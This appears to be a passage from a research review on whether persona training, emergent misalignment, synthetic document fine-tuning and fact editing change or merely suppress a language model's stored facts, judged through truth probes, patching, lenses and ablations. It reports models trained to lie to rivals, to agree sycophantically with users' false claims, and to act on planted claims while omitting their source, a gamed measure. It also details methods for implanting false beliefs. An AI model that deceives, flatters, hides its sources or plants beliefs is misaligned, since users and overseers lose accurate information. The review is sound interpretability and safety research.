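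Cross-model patching makes the same replacement, but with activations from a different model. When the researchers put an activation from the base model into a post-trained model, the verdict almost always changed as expected. Patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-trained models can still use the base model's representations of facts but also develop new ones that the base model can't use. We would expect this if training mostly adds to existing representations. If patching from an original model into its persona version failed, that would suggest the persona model no longer processes the fact as the original did.

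Truth directions also carried over from the base model to the chat model. Du and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On six sets of statements, a probe from base Llama classified the chat model's activations about as well as the chat model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction was about as effective as steering it with its own.

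Not every direction is this stable between related models. Post-training changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth. The researchers also extracted from each model a refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the chat model's direction made the chat model refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

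*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes can find a "truth direction" in any large network by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes scored an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomised model and 1.0 on the pretrained model. A probe that works on a persona model has therefore picked up something the model learned, though it may not be truth.

### Fifteen historical characters

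Sturgeon and colleagues chose characters from the past because their mistakes are well documented and modern models reliably know the correct facts. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. These are examples for Darwin:

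| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Other categories contained modern facts that the character couldn't have known and simple facts that people have accepted in every era. The main comparison was between the two kinds of false statement, which covered the same topics.

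The team changed Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B in five ways:

- **Prompt:** a description of the character, its era, its style and the limits of its knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never named the character.
- **Persona SFT:** training on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
- **OCT:** the full character-training method, with a separate constitution for each character.
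- **Emergent misalignment:** training on bad medical advice, with no historical character.

Emergent misalignment belongs in the comparison because it changes a model's character even though the training data never describes the new one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* produced it by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about ordinary subjects such as car maintenance and career development.

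The first four methods differed in how well they got Llama to adopt the character. With the prompt, Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time, and a judge rated its general outlook 59 out of 100 for fidelity. Persona SFT scored 98% and 87, while putting 32 examples in the prompt scored only 50% and 30. Any lack of change inside the model after persona SFT therefore isn't due to a failure to adopt the character.

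The researchers compared models on the calibrated scale, where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The lift is the score after training minus the score before. After persona SFT, the characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 on Llama, a lift of 0.05, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before the model had any persona, already well above 0. Old scientific errors sound more plausible than claims such as "Paris is in Japan", so the lift is more informative than the score after training.

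The team also used two behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. In both, the team first inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier output. In the challenge test, the user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim. In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and Sonnet judged whether the model's reasoning was consistent with it.

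### How far each kind of training went

These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Probe result | Defended the claim | Reasoned consistently from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| OCT | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe column mixes different measures. The figure for persona SFT is the lift in the characters' false beliefs. The figure for OCT is how much larger the lift in those beliefs was than the lift in false claims the character would reject, measured at layer 30. The figure for emergent misalignment is the lift in claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, measured at layer 56. The behavioural scores for emergent misalignment, however, cover all 13 kinds of statement in the test, including simple facts about geography.

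A fairer way to compare persona SFT and OCT is to measure how much more each method raised probe scores for false claims the characters believe than for false claims they would reject. At layer 56, this difference was 0.20 for OCT, and positive for all 15 characters, but −0.03 for persona SFT. On Qwen, the two methods were closer, at 0.09 for OCT and 0.05 for persona SFT.

Persona SFT also looks shallow in the challenge test. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, speaking as Darwin, asserts that the aether carries light. When challenged, it withdraws the claim but stays in character, replying "I confess I am no physicist" and saying that it shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. Across the 15 characters, the Llama models defended 65% of the true statements their characters would accept, 14% of the characters' false beliefs, and 0.5% of the false claims the characters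 would reject.

The retractions are evidence against a change in belief, but they don't rule out erasure, because a model that had lost the right answer could also back down. The Darwin persona backs down without saying that light needs no medium, and the judges recorded only whether the model stood by its claim.

Comparing persona SFT with the prompt gives better evidence against erasure. On the probe's uncalibrated scale, the prompt alone separated the two kinds of false statement by 0.86, and adding persona SFT increased the gap to 0.93. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. In both cases, the gap arose because scores fell less for the characters' false beliefs than for other statements.

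OCT models behaved as if they were much more committed to their characters' beliefs, defending 62% of them but only 13.5% of the false claims their characters would reject. We would expect this if the models' beliefs had changed, but also if the models had become very good at staying in character. Both the constitution and the self-descriptions train the model to speak as someone who holds those views.

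General knowledge tests give little sign that OCT routinely destroys facts. Maiya and colleagues tested three of their OCT characters. The loving character changed Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 67.4% to 65.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 74.1% to 74.4%. The exception was a malicious character, whose constitution told it to give plausible but misleading information. It lowered Llama's MMLU score to 53.9%. Qwen's fell only to 73.5%, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. This suggests that Qwen kept most of its general knowledge but became more prone to falsehoods. Llama's larger MMLU drop could reflect either lost knowledge or a greater tendency towards falsehoods.

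For emergent misalignment, the behavioural and probe results differ. On Llama, the probe lift was 0.29 for historical denial, 0.16 for conspiracy theories and 0.01 for simple facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. Yet the model often defended false claims in every category, including false claims about simple facts. Defending a claim therefore isn't good evidence that this model represents it as true. A general tendency to defend any statement doesn't explain the results either, because the model defended 56% of false statements but only 35% of true ones.

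After training on bad medical advice, probe scores rose for false claims about subjects such as Stalin and the Holocaust, even though the training data doesn't teach claims about them. The scores rose further with more training, from 0.21 after 4,000 examples to 0.28 after 7,049. A model trained on three harmful datasets reached 0.51, though scores for ordinary false statements also rose in the most heavily trained models.

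### Modern truths the character would deny

This study's closest thing to a test for lost facts uses statements that are true today but the character would have rejected. If training a model as Darwin erased its knowledge of continental drift, the probe score for "The continents drift" should fall relative to the scores for truths Darwin accepted.

Persona SFT barely changed the truth-probe results. Sturgeon and colleagues found a relative fall of 0.04 on Llama at layer 56 and 0.01 on Qwen, which they treat as no effect. A separate comparison on Llama, at layer 30, found no significant difference for prompts, examples or persona SFT. That result deserves less weight because the team trained the probe on plain text but applied it to chat-formatted text, where its ability to tell true from false dropped to chance between layers 24 and 30.

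On Llama, probe scores for modern truths that the character would deny fell by 0.146 after OCT, relative to accepted truths, when measured with a native probe (one trained afresh on the persona model). The fall didn't appear with a frozen probe, which was trained on the original model and reused. On Qwen, the scores fell much less, by 0.036 with the native probe and 0.043 with the frozen one. In a separate behavioural test, OCT versions of Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the rate rose for all 15 characters.

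Most of the denied facts were probably suppressed rather than erased. The probe score fell by 0.146, about a seventh of the distance between a typical true statement and a typical false one, while denials increased by more than a third of all answers, so many of the denied statements probably still scored much closer to true than to false. The team also tested its OCT models with the character's prompt in place, and a prompt that limits a character's knowledge can produce denials by itself.

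The average score can fall only slightly even if a few facts are lost. If the scores for 15 of 100 statements fell from 1 to 0 and the other 85 did not change, the average would fall by 0.15, almost exactly as it did. Scoring each modern truth beside a false alternative, such as "The continents have never moved", could distinguish this case from a slight fall in all the scores.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Sturgeon and colleagues matched the topics of their two kinds of false statement but couldn't precisely match those of the true ones. Truths that a Victorian would deny may differ from truths he would accept in other ways, such as how technical they sound.

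### What a rotated truth direction could mean

The native and frozen probes disagree because OCT changed the truth direction. Researchers often measure such a change by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. These are the cosines between the truth direction in the original Llama model and the one in each trained version:

| Trained version | Layer | Cosine |
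|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT, average of 30 characters | 30 | 0.97 |
| Persona SFT, average of 15 characters | 56 | 0.82 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 |
| OCT, average of 15 characters | 56 | 0.40 |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the truth direction's "near-perfect stability" under persona SFT (0.97) with its rotation under emergent misalignment (0.58), but those figures come from different layers. At layer 56, persona SFT also rotated the direction somewhat, and OCT rotated it more than emergent misalignment did. Yet OCT changed what the probe scored as true less than emergent misalignment did, so the amount of rotation is a poor measure of how far a model's beliefs have moved.

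The least worrying explanation for a rotation is that the model has stored the same information in a different format. Suppose one number in the activations was high for true statements and low for false ones before training, and a different number follows that pattern afterward. With a frozen probe, the model would appear to have lost the distinction, but a native probe would still detect it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) therefore compares truth directions both by their cosine and by how well a probe trained on one task works on another. Only the second measure shows whether the old probe still sorts statements correctly.

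A native probe can mislead in the opposite direction by learning a property other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained one version of Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival in the test. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it got nearly every comparison backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

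The first probe failed because, with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could learn to track either one. Probes on persona models have the same problem. The original and native probes both learned from simple statements about topics such as cities and translations, on which Darwin and modern science mostly agree. A native probe could therefore partly track what the character would say.

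In a hypothetical example, suppose the activations of a Darwin model contain one number for whether a statement is true and another for whether Darwin would assert it. A probe gives 80% of its weight to the first and 20% to the second.

| Statement | True | Darwin would say it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| The continents drift | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
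| The aether transmits light | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probe works perfectly on the cities, so the usual checks wouldn't reveal a problem. But it lowers the score for continental drift by 0.2 and raises the score for the aether by 0.2, even though the model's record of what is true hasn't changed. In OCT's results on Llama, scores fell by 0.146 for modern truths and rose by 0.201 for the characters' false beliefs. A probe that slightly picks up the character's opinions could produce both changes.

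Sturgeon and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. They trained another probe to tell the characters' false beliefs from false claims the characters would reject. Its direction was almost at right angles to the OCT models' truth directions, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.06. When they removed this direction from the activations, 61% of the rise in false beliefs remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. Most of the rise must therefore come from something other than this one direction, although the activations could represent the character's opinions in more than one direction.

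The strongest check kept the original truth direction but recalculated the 0 and 1 marks for the OCT model. Because the direction was fixed before persona training, that training can't have fitted it to the character's opinions. On Llama, the characters' false beliefs still rose by 0.39 relative to the false claims they would reject, and the difference was positive for all 15 characters. With the old marks, the difference was only 0.04. The rise looks real, but its size depends heavily on which marks are used.

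This difference also affects how to interpret the frozen probe's results, which showed no fall in the scores of modern truths. The two kinds of false statement had nearly equal scores before training. If they had started exactly level, a rise from 0.04 to 0.39 would mean that OCT had shrunk the distance between true and false statements along the old direction to about a tenth of its original size. A probe calibrated before training would then be too insensitive to detect a modest fall. The recalibration check covers the characters' false beliefs, so it doesn't settle whether the scores of modern truths fell.

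The result for emergent misalignment holds up better under a similar test. On Llama, the frozen probe, still using the original model's reference points, gave a lift of 0.48 for historical denial, larger than the native probe's 0.29. The same was true of both Qwen models. Whatever property the probe measures, denials of atrocities moved towards the true end of the original model's scale.

Relying on one type of probe would be a mistake. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different prompts, which left its weights unchanged. When he trained a new probe for each prompt, the AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe scored at least 0.875 with every prompt. But in another experiment, where the model had to work out the secret value from a comparison, frozen probes scored 0.282 and new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both types.

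The game also shows that a low cosine between two probes doesn't prove that the model changed. At the final layer, probes trained on allies alone had cosines of only 0.53 to 0.59 with probes trained on both groups, although all of them used activations from the same model. Changing a probe's training examples can therefore alter its direction as much as emergent misalignment did. The game's secret was in the prompt, so these experiments don't test stored facts. For persona models, the results suggest training a probe on some disputed topics as well as agreed ones, so that it can't simply track the character's opinions, then testing it on disputed topics left out of training.

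### Plausibility, chat format and small training sets

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track plausibility. This risk matters more for the characters' false beliefs than for statements about cities, because educated people once wrote confidently about the aether. The study's controls reduce the concern. On Llama, prompting with 32 facts from the character's own life gave the character's false beliefs an advantage of 0.88 on the uncalibrated scale at layer 30. Facts from other characters' lives gave 0.67, and neutral Wikipedia-style facts gave 0.33. Much of the effect therefore came from putting any historical biography in the prompt, and some came from text with no biography.

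Probe scores were also weakly correlated with behaviour. Among 1,800 false beliefs in the persona SFT models, the defence rate was about 7% for scores one standard deviation below average and about 27% for scores one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21 for the scores and 0.15 for the change in a statement's score. Because the pattern also held for the changes, it can't be due only to some statements having been more plausible from the start.

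Chat formatting is a smaller problem at the deeper layer. On ordinary true and false statements in chat format, the plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama at layer 56 and 0.99 on Qwen at layer 24. This supports using the layer 56 results for Llama and treating those from layer 30 with caution.

The size of the training set is harder to dismiss. Persona SFT used only 300 answers per character, and all 15 characters answered the same questions. The published examples for Darwin ask who he is, whether people can truly change, and what smell brings back a memory. Such questions teach a model Darwin's voice and life story but very little of his science, so it isn't surprising that the model's record of scientific facts hardly changed. Training a persona on thousands of confident answers about outdated physics could change that record more, through the interference between related facts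 that Kaplan and colleagues describe.

The researchers addressed part of this by training models as Ada Lovelace on as many examples as they used for emergent misalignment, with the same training settings:

| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe lift | Defended | Reasoned consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 4,000 examples | −0.03 | 2% | 32% |
| Misaligned, 4,000 examples | +0.18 | 49% | 90% |
| Lovelace, 7,049 examples | +0.17 | 3% | 26% |
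| Misaligned, 7,049 examples | +0.44 | 46% | 91% |

Training on more examples didn't make the Lovelace models defend their claims. Their probe lift rose on Llama but fell from 0.07 to −0.05 on Qwen, so there is no clear trend. The number of examples therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between persona SFT and emergent misalignment. However, the experiment covers only one character and doesn't test whether answers full of false claims would have a greater effect than answers about Lovelace's life.

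### Selecting a character or reshaping a worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona SFT selects a character the model could already play, much as the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues predicts. They think emergent misalignment instead changes the model's worldview, and that OCT begins to do so on the larger model. Their claim about persona SFT has good support. A prompt produced nearly the same pattern as persona SFT, modern truths kept their scores, and the models usually withdrew their characters' false claims when challenged.

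The claim about emergent misalignment is less secure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour was highly sensitive to minor details of the training data and that a small number of good examples could initially remove it. Changes in the model's weights and gradients didn't reliably coincide with changes in its behaviour. If a few examples can reverse a worldview, it seems more like a character the model can adopt and drop. But the paper measured different internal signals, so it doesn't account for the higher truth scores.

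In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) reported a result that seems to contradict the worldview account. They trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each to assert a false claim about one of 12 facts the model had known well. After training, every version asserted its false claim. Misalignment was highest in versions where a truth probe still scored the true fact well above the false claim, and lowest where the false claim had replaced the true fact. With one outlier excluded, this gap in probe scores had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on a standard set of questions about unrelated topics.

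The two studies can both be right because they probed different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact that the model had learned to contradict, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities that were unrelated to the training data. Training a model to say things it represents as false might make it act like a dishonest character, which might then affect how it represents other subjects. In that case, the facts it was trained to contradict would be suppressed, even if its beliefs about other things had shifted. Researchers could check this by probing the correct medical facts in a model trained on bad medical advice.

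Results from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also suggest that a lower probe score does not prove a model has lost a fact. They trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. As the answers became more wrong, the truth probe had more trouble telling them from correct ones. The models also gave wrong answers to open questions, but in multiple-choice questions their output probabilities still favoured the correct answers. From the probe and the open answers alone, one might have concluded that the models had adopted the errors.

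The same check would help with OCT's modern truths. Suppose a Darwin model denies continental drift and its probe score falls. If it still gives "the continents move" a higher probability than "the continents are fixed" in a multiple-choice question, training has not erased the fact.

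## What a changed belief looks like: models trained on false facts

After persona SFT, Llama defended only 14% of its characters' false beliefs when challenged. This low rate suggests a shallow change only if a model whose beliefs really had changed would defend them more often. To check this, researchers need a comparison model trained to take a false claim as true, with no character involved.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which uses many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Their tests challenged the models more harshly than the test for historical characters did, so the patterns can be compared but not the exact percentages.

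### Forty thousand documents about one claim

SDF starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises thousands of these documents. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages made the model less likely to bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations.

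They implanted 24 claims, one per model, at four levels of plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Technical, false on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False account of an event the model had read about | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| False account of an event after the model's training data ended | Assad's regime crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |

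They compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. One was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote to persuade the model of the claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites part of an MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject.

### Three measures of belief depth

The first measure is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models both used their claims in such tasks, except for many of the obviously false ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one piece of the story without connecting it to the rest.

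The second is whether the claim withstands pressure, and prompting failed here too. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still replied that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model replied that voters had rejected it. In debates with Claude Sonnet 4, SDF models usually kept their claims and defended them with details from the documents. Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

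For the third measure, the researchers trained truth probes on the edited models' activations and counted a success only when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. SDF and prompting both did well on all but the most obviously false claims. But the prompted models often gave up their claims under pressure, so success on this measure doesn't establish a lasting change of belief. When the researchers added the instruction for models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe results shifted away from the false claim more in prompted models than in SDF models.

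A stricter test is whether any linear probe can distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other topics about which they implanted nothing. They tested each topic with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

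A probe's ability to detect an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on a feature that tracks how normal something is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that SDF and other narrow training themselves leave traces in the activations. A probe that separates a character's claims from ordinary truths could be detecting these traces.

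### Claims that contradict too much

The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems and to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes models as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs, and the gravity model fits that description.

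How plausible a false claim was beforehand largely predicted how well training implanted it. On most measures, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between claims. Historical characters' errors probably differ in the same way. A Victorian's mistaken date should be easier to implant than his denial of continental drift, which conflicts with much of what the model knows about geology.

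### A model that accepts whatever its prompt supplies

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that believes any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. Each training example put a false claim there, followed by a document that treated it as true, and the model learned to predict only the document. The main model, a version of Qwen3-8B, trained on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts. The researchers also added everyday questions, with the marked part missing, empty or irrelevant, to keep the model's behavior otherwise normal.

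The researchers then gave the model claims in the prompt that it had never seen. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on a claim too, but it almost always said that the claim came from the prompt.

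The trained model did less well when challenged. After a user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, it maintained the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models that had received a full SDF run on that claim maintained it more often. Model size is also a concern, because Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims but usually cited the prompt, so its belief rate never passed 0.2. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary SDF works as well or better on larger models, so the difficulty seems to be getting a large model to treat a prompt as knowledge.

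### Looking for the word "false" in the activations

A model may go along with a claim while still registering it as false. To look for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation in the middle of the network is pushing the model towards. For layer l, the lens fits a matrix J_l that approximates how a small change in that layer's activation h_l would change the final activation. It then scores every token in the vocabulary as the model itself does at the end:

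token scores = U · norm(J_l h_l)

Here norm is the model's own final rescaling step, and U holds its stored vector for each token. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. These are the average counts across the middle and later layers, at the point where the model has just read the claim:

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
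|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept its prompt | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept its prompt | False | 0.013 |

The SDF rows are the most convincing because these models stopped reacting to the false claim they were trained on but still reacted to other falsehoods. The model trained to accept its prompt reacted to none of them. New lenses fitted to each trained model gave the same result, which is evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning only moved the information to where the original lens couldn't find it.

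A low count in the last row might mean that the model had stopped checking statements, not that it took the claim as true. Training had dulled the reaction to false statements in general. When they appeared in the system prompt outside the marked part, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The count also failed to predict which claims the model would defend (correlation 0.03).

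A lens reading on a persona model would be informative mainly if it were high. If a Darwin model asserted that the aether carries light while the lens showed "wrong" in its middle layers, that would be good evidence of suppression. A low reading could mean either that the model's belief has changed or that it produces the persona's statements without checking whether each one is true.

### Why rewarding silence weakens the measure

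Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding an answer only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as the source. They define the belief rate in almost exactly the same way. A model can earn that reward by taking the claim as true or by learning not to mention where it came from.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers rely on a claim, but 30 of those include a phrase such as "according to the provided facts" and so don't count as belief. The belief rate is 30%. If training removes the phrase and changes nothing else, the rate doubles to 60%.

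The failed attempts show that this can happen. In one, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0. In the final version, the model stuck to its claim when challenged in 55% of conversations, up only from 47%, though the reward didn't directly target this measure. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward makes the behavioural scores harder to trust, which is one reason they used the lens. After this training, the lens count did predict which claims the model would defend, with a correlation of −0.37.

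### Whether the original fact survives

When Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake claim, reasoned about oven temperatures, it noted that 350°F is common advice but chose 450°F. The model still had access to the right answer but had come to rate it below the wrong one. The gravity model's ability to identify its own false law supports the same conclusion.

The model trained to accept its prompt gives clearer evidence. Without the marked part of the prompt, it gave the usual answer, and its belief in the false claims stayed at the untrained level, at the learning rate the researchers chose. With that part present, the same weights produced the false claim with almost no sign of "false" in the activations. Such a lens reading therefore isn't evidence that the knowledge was erased.

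Some apparent recoveries are not evidence that the original knowledge survived. Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a simulated web search that returned the true account, and belief in the implanted claims fell sharply. But the models could have simply adopted the answer in the search result, since a search result with the false account swayed the original model about as strongly.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem by using models whose facts they had edited directly. The editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change MLP weights so that, for example, a model says Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The researchers used 3,000 edits to find a single set of weights in the edited layer that they could switch off to undo many different edits. They then applied it to edits they hadn't used to find it.

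On these unseen edits, the three models ranked the original answer above the new one 68–82% of the time, compared with 0–7% with the edits intact. Weakening the new answer could be enough to cause this, but in 60–78% of cases the model's top choice also matched its top choice before editing. A set of switches fitted to other facts can't contain the answer about Marie Curie, so the network must have kept it. Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to later layers, which attend too strongly to an exaggerated signal from the edited layer.

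These edits alter one layer or a few neighbouring ones, so it isn't surprising that the old fact survives elsewhere. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests this is also why edited facts are lost more easily in later training than facts from pretraining. Models learn pretraining facts from many different wordings and probably store them across many layers. SDF also uses varied wordings, so it may change more layers than these edits do.

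To test whether the original knowledge survives, researchers could take the model with 20 implanted falsehoods, retrain it on the correct answers for ten, and ask open questions about the other ten. The false claims about events after the training data ended would serve as a control, since the model never had a right answer to recover.

SDF can also change a model's beliefs about things the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were, while models trained on one claim with SDF gave 0.343. Their confidence in real things didn't fall. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, SDF shifted unrelated beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model. Those beliefs were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model, but it didn't always adjust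 beliefs that the new claim should have changed.

### Many sources or one character

An SDF corpus presents a claim as common knowledge, while a persona corpus presents it as something a character says. The authority of the cited sources had little effect on belief when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their SDF documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Even a notice at the top of each document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, reduced belief only in the obviously false claims.

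The variety of the documents mattered more. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to something else. Training on a character who repeats an opinion in the same voice resembles training on the paraphrases, and might teach a model to state the opinion without connecting it to much else.

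The conversational format of persona data is less of an obstacle to changing beliefs. Chats in which an assistant asserted a false claim were as effective as documents at implanting it, provided that the model was also trained on the user's messages. Belief was weaker when the model was trained only on the assistant's replies, as is usual in SFT.

In the experiment closest to persona training, each training chat began with a system prompt that set out the false account, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the model didn't believe the claim at all. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, persona training could teach a character false claims in the same way, and the facts would be suppressed while the model is in character.

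Persona fine-tuning usually gives weaker cues than this. Nothing labels Darwin's views as false, and the finished model may have no prompt to remove, so the pretence could be permanent. Persona SFT also used far less training data, with only 300 answers for each historical character, while SDF typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about one claim before belief appeared.

Conversations may also spread an outlook to more of a model's behaviour than documents do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, which changed their behaviour on a separate test of gender bias. SDF documents about subjects such as factory farming changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions but not their behaviour in later tasks. This seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did act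 on what they had read, but political attitudes aren't facts with a right answer. Training a model on a character could change many of its attitudes without changing its knowledge of facts such as oven temperatures.

A direct comparison would train two models on the same false claim, using the same amount of text for each. The first model would see the claim presented as fact in textbooks, news reports and manuals. The second would see it asserted only by a single character, in letters and conversations on equally varied subjects. Researchers would then question both models out of character. If the second model defended the claim as firmly as the first and applied it as widely, attributing a falsehood to a character would do little to stop a model from believing it.

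## Interventions inside the model: where a known fact is overridden

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also change part of the computation and check whether the answer changes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used both methods to study several forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. At layer 18, a probe could identify perfectly which form the model was producing, but removing that information there had little effect on the output. Removing it at layers 22 and 26 disrupted the output about 80 times as much.

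Ablation removes a component's output. Activation patching, which Du and colleagues used, swaps activations between runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carries the difference between the two answers. But the copied activation may have supplied "Paris" itself, so a patch that restores an answer doesn't prove that the second run already contained it. Ablation avoids this problem because removing a component's output can't supply the answer.

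Most of the relevant experiments study models that answer a question correctly on its own but wrongly after the user states a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues found this error more often in warm models. The weights are the same with both prompts, so the model must still store the fact. The experiments try to find the stage at which the model overrides it.

### Heads that help a model disagree

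The attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has 208 heads in all.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads that respond to errors. In one set of prompts, a user gave a right or wrong trivia answer and asked, "Am I correct?" Another set asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey measured how much each head's average output differed between right and wrong answers. The two sets used different trivia, so shared subject matter couldn't explain a match between their results.

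In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads that responded most to users' errors (the sycophancy heads) were also among the top 15 for false statements, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, this overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. In the seven models tested with instructions to lie, the heads that responded to those instructions overlapped with the sycophancy heads by 25–74%.

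Pandey then set the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. A test in which users stated wrong beliefs would therefore have shown a large drop in accuracy, even though the model's knowledge was intact.

Pandey concludes that these heads detect the error and that sycophantic models agree with the user anyway. The ablation suggests only that the heads help turn detection of an error into disagreement. If the model could detect errors only through these heads, removing them should have reduced its accuracy towards guessing. It did not, so the model must have another way to detect them. The heads' shared direction in Gemma also promotes words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other, so removing it may simply make the model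 less likely to answer "no" when a user asks "Am I correct?"

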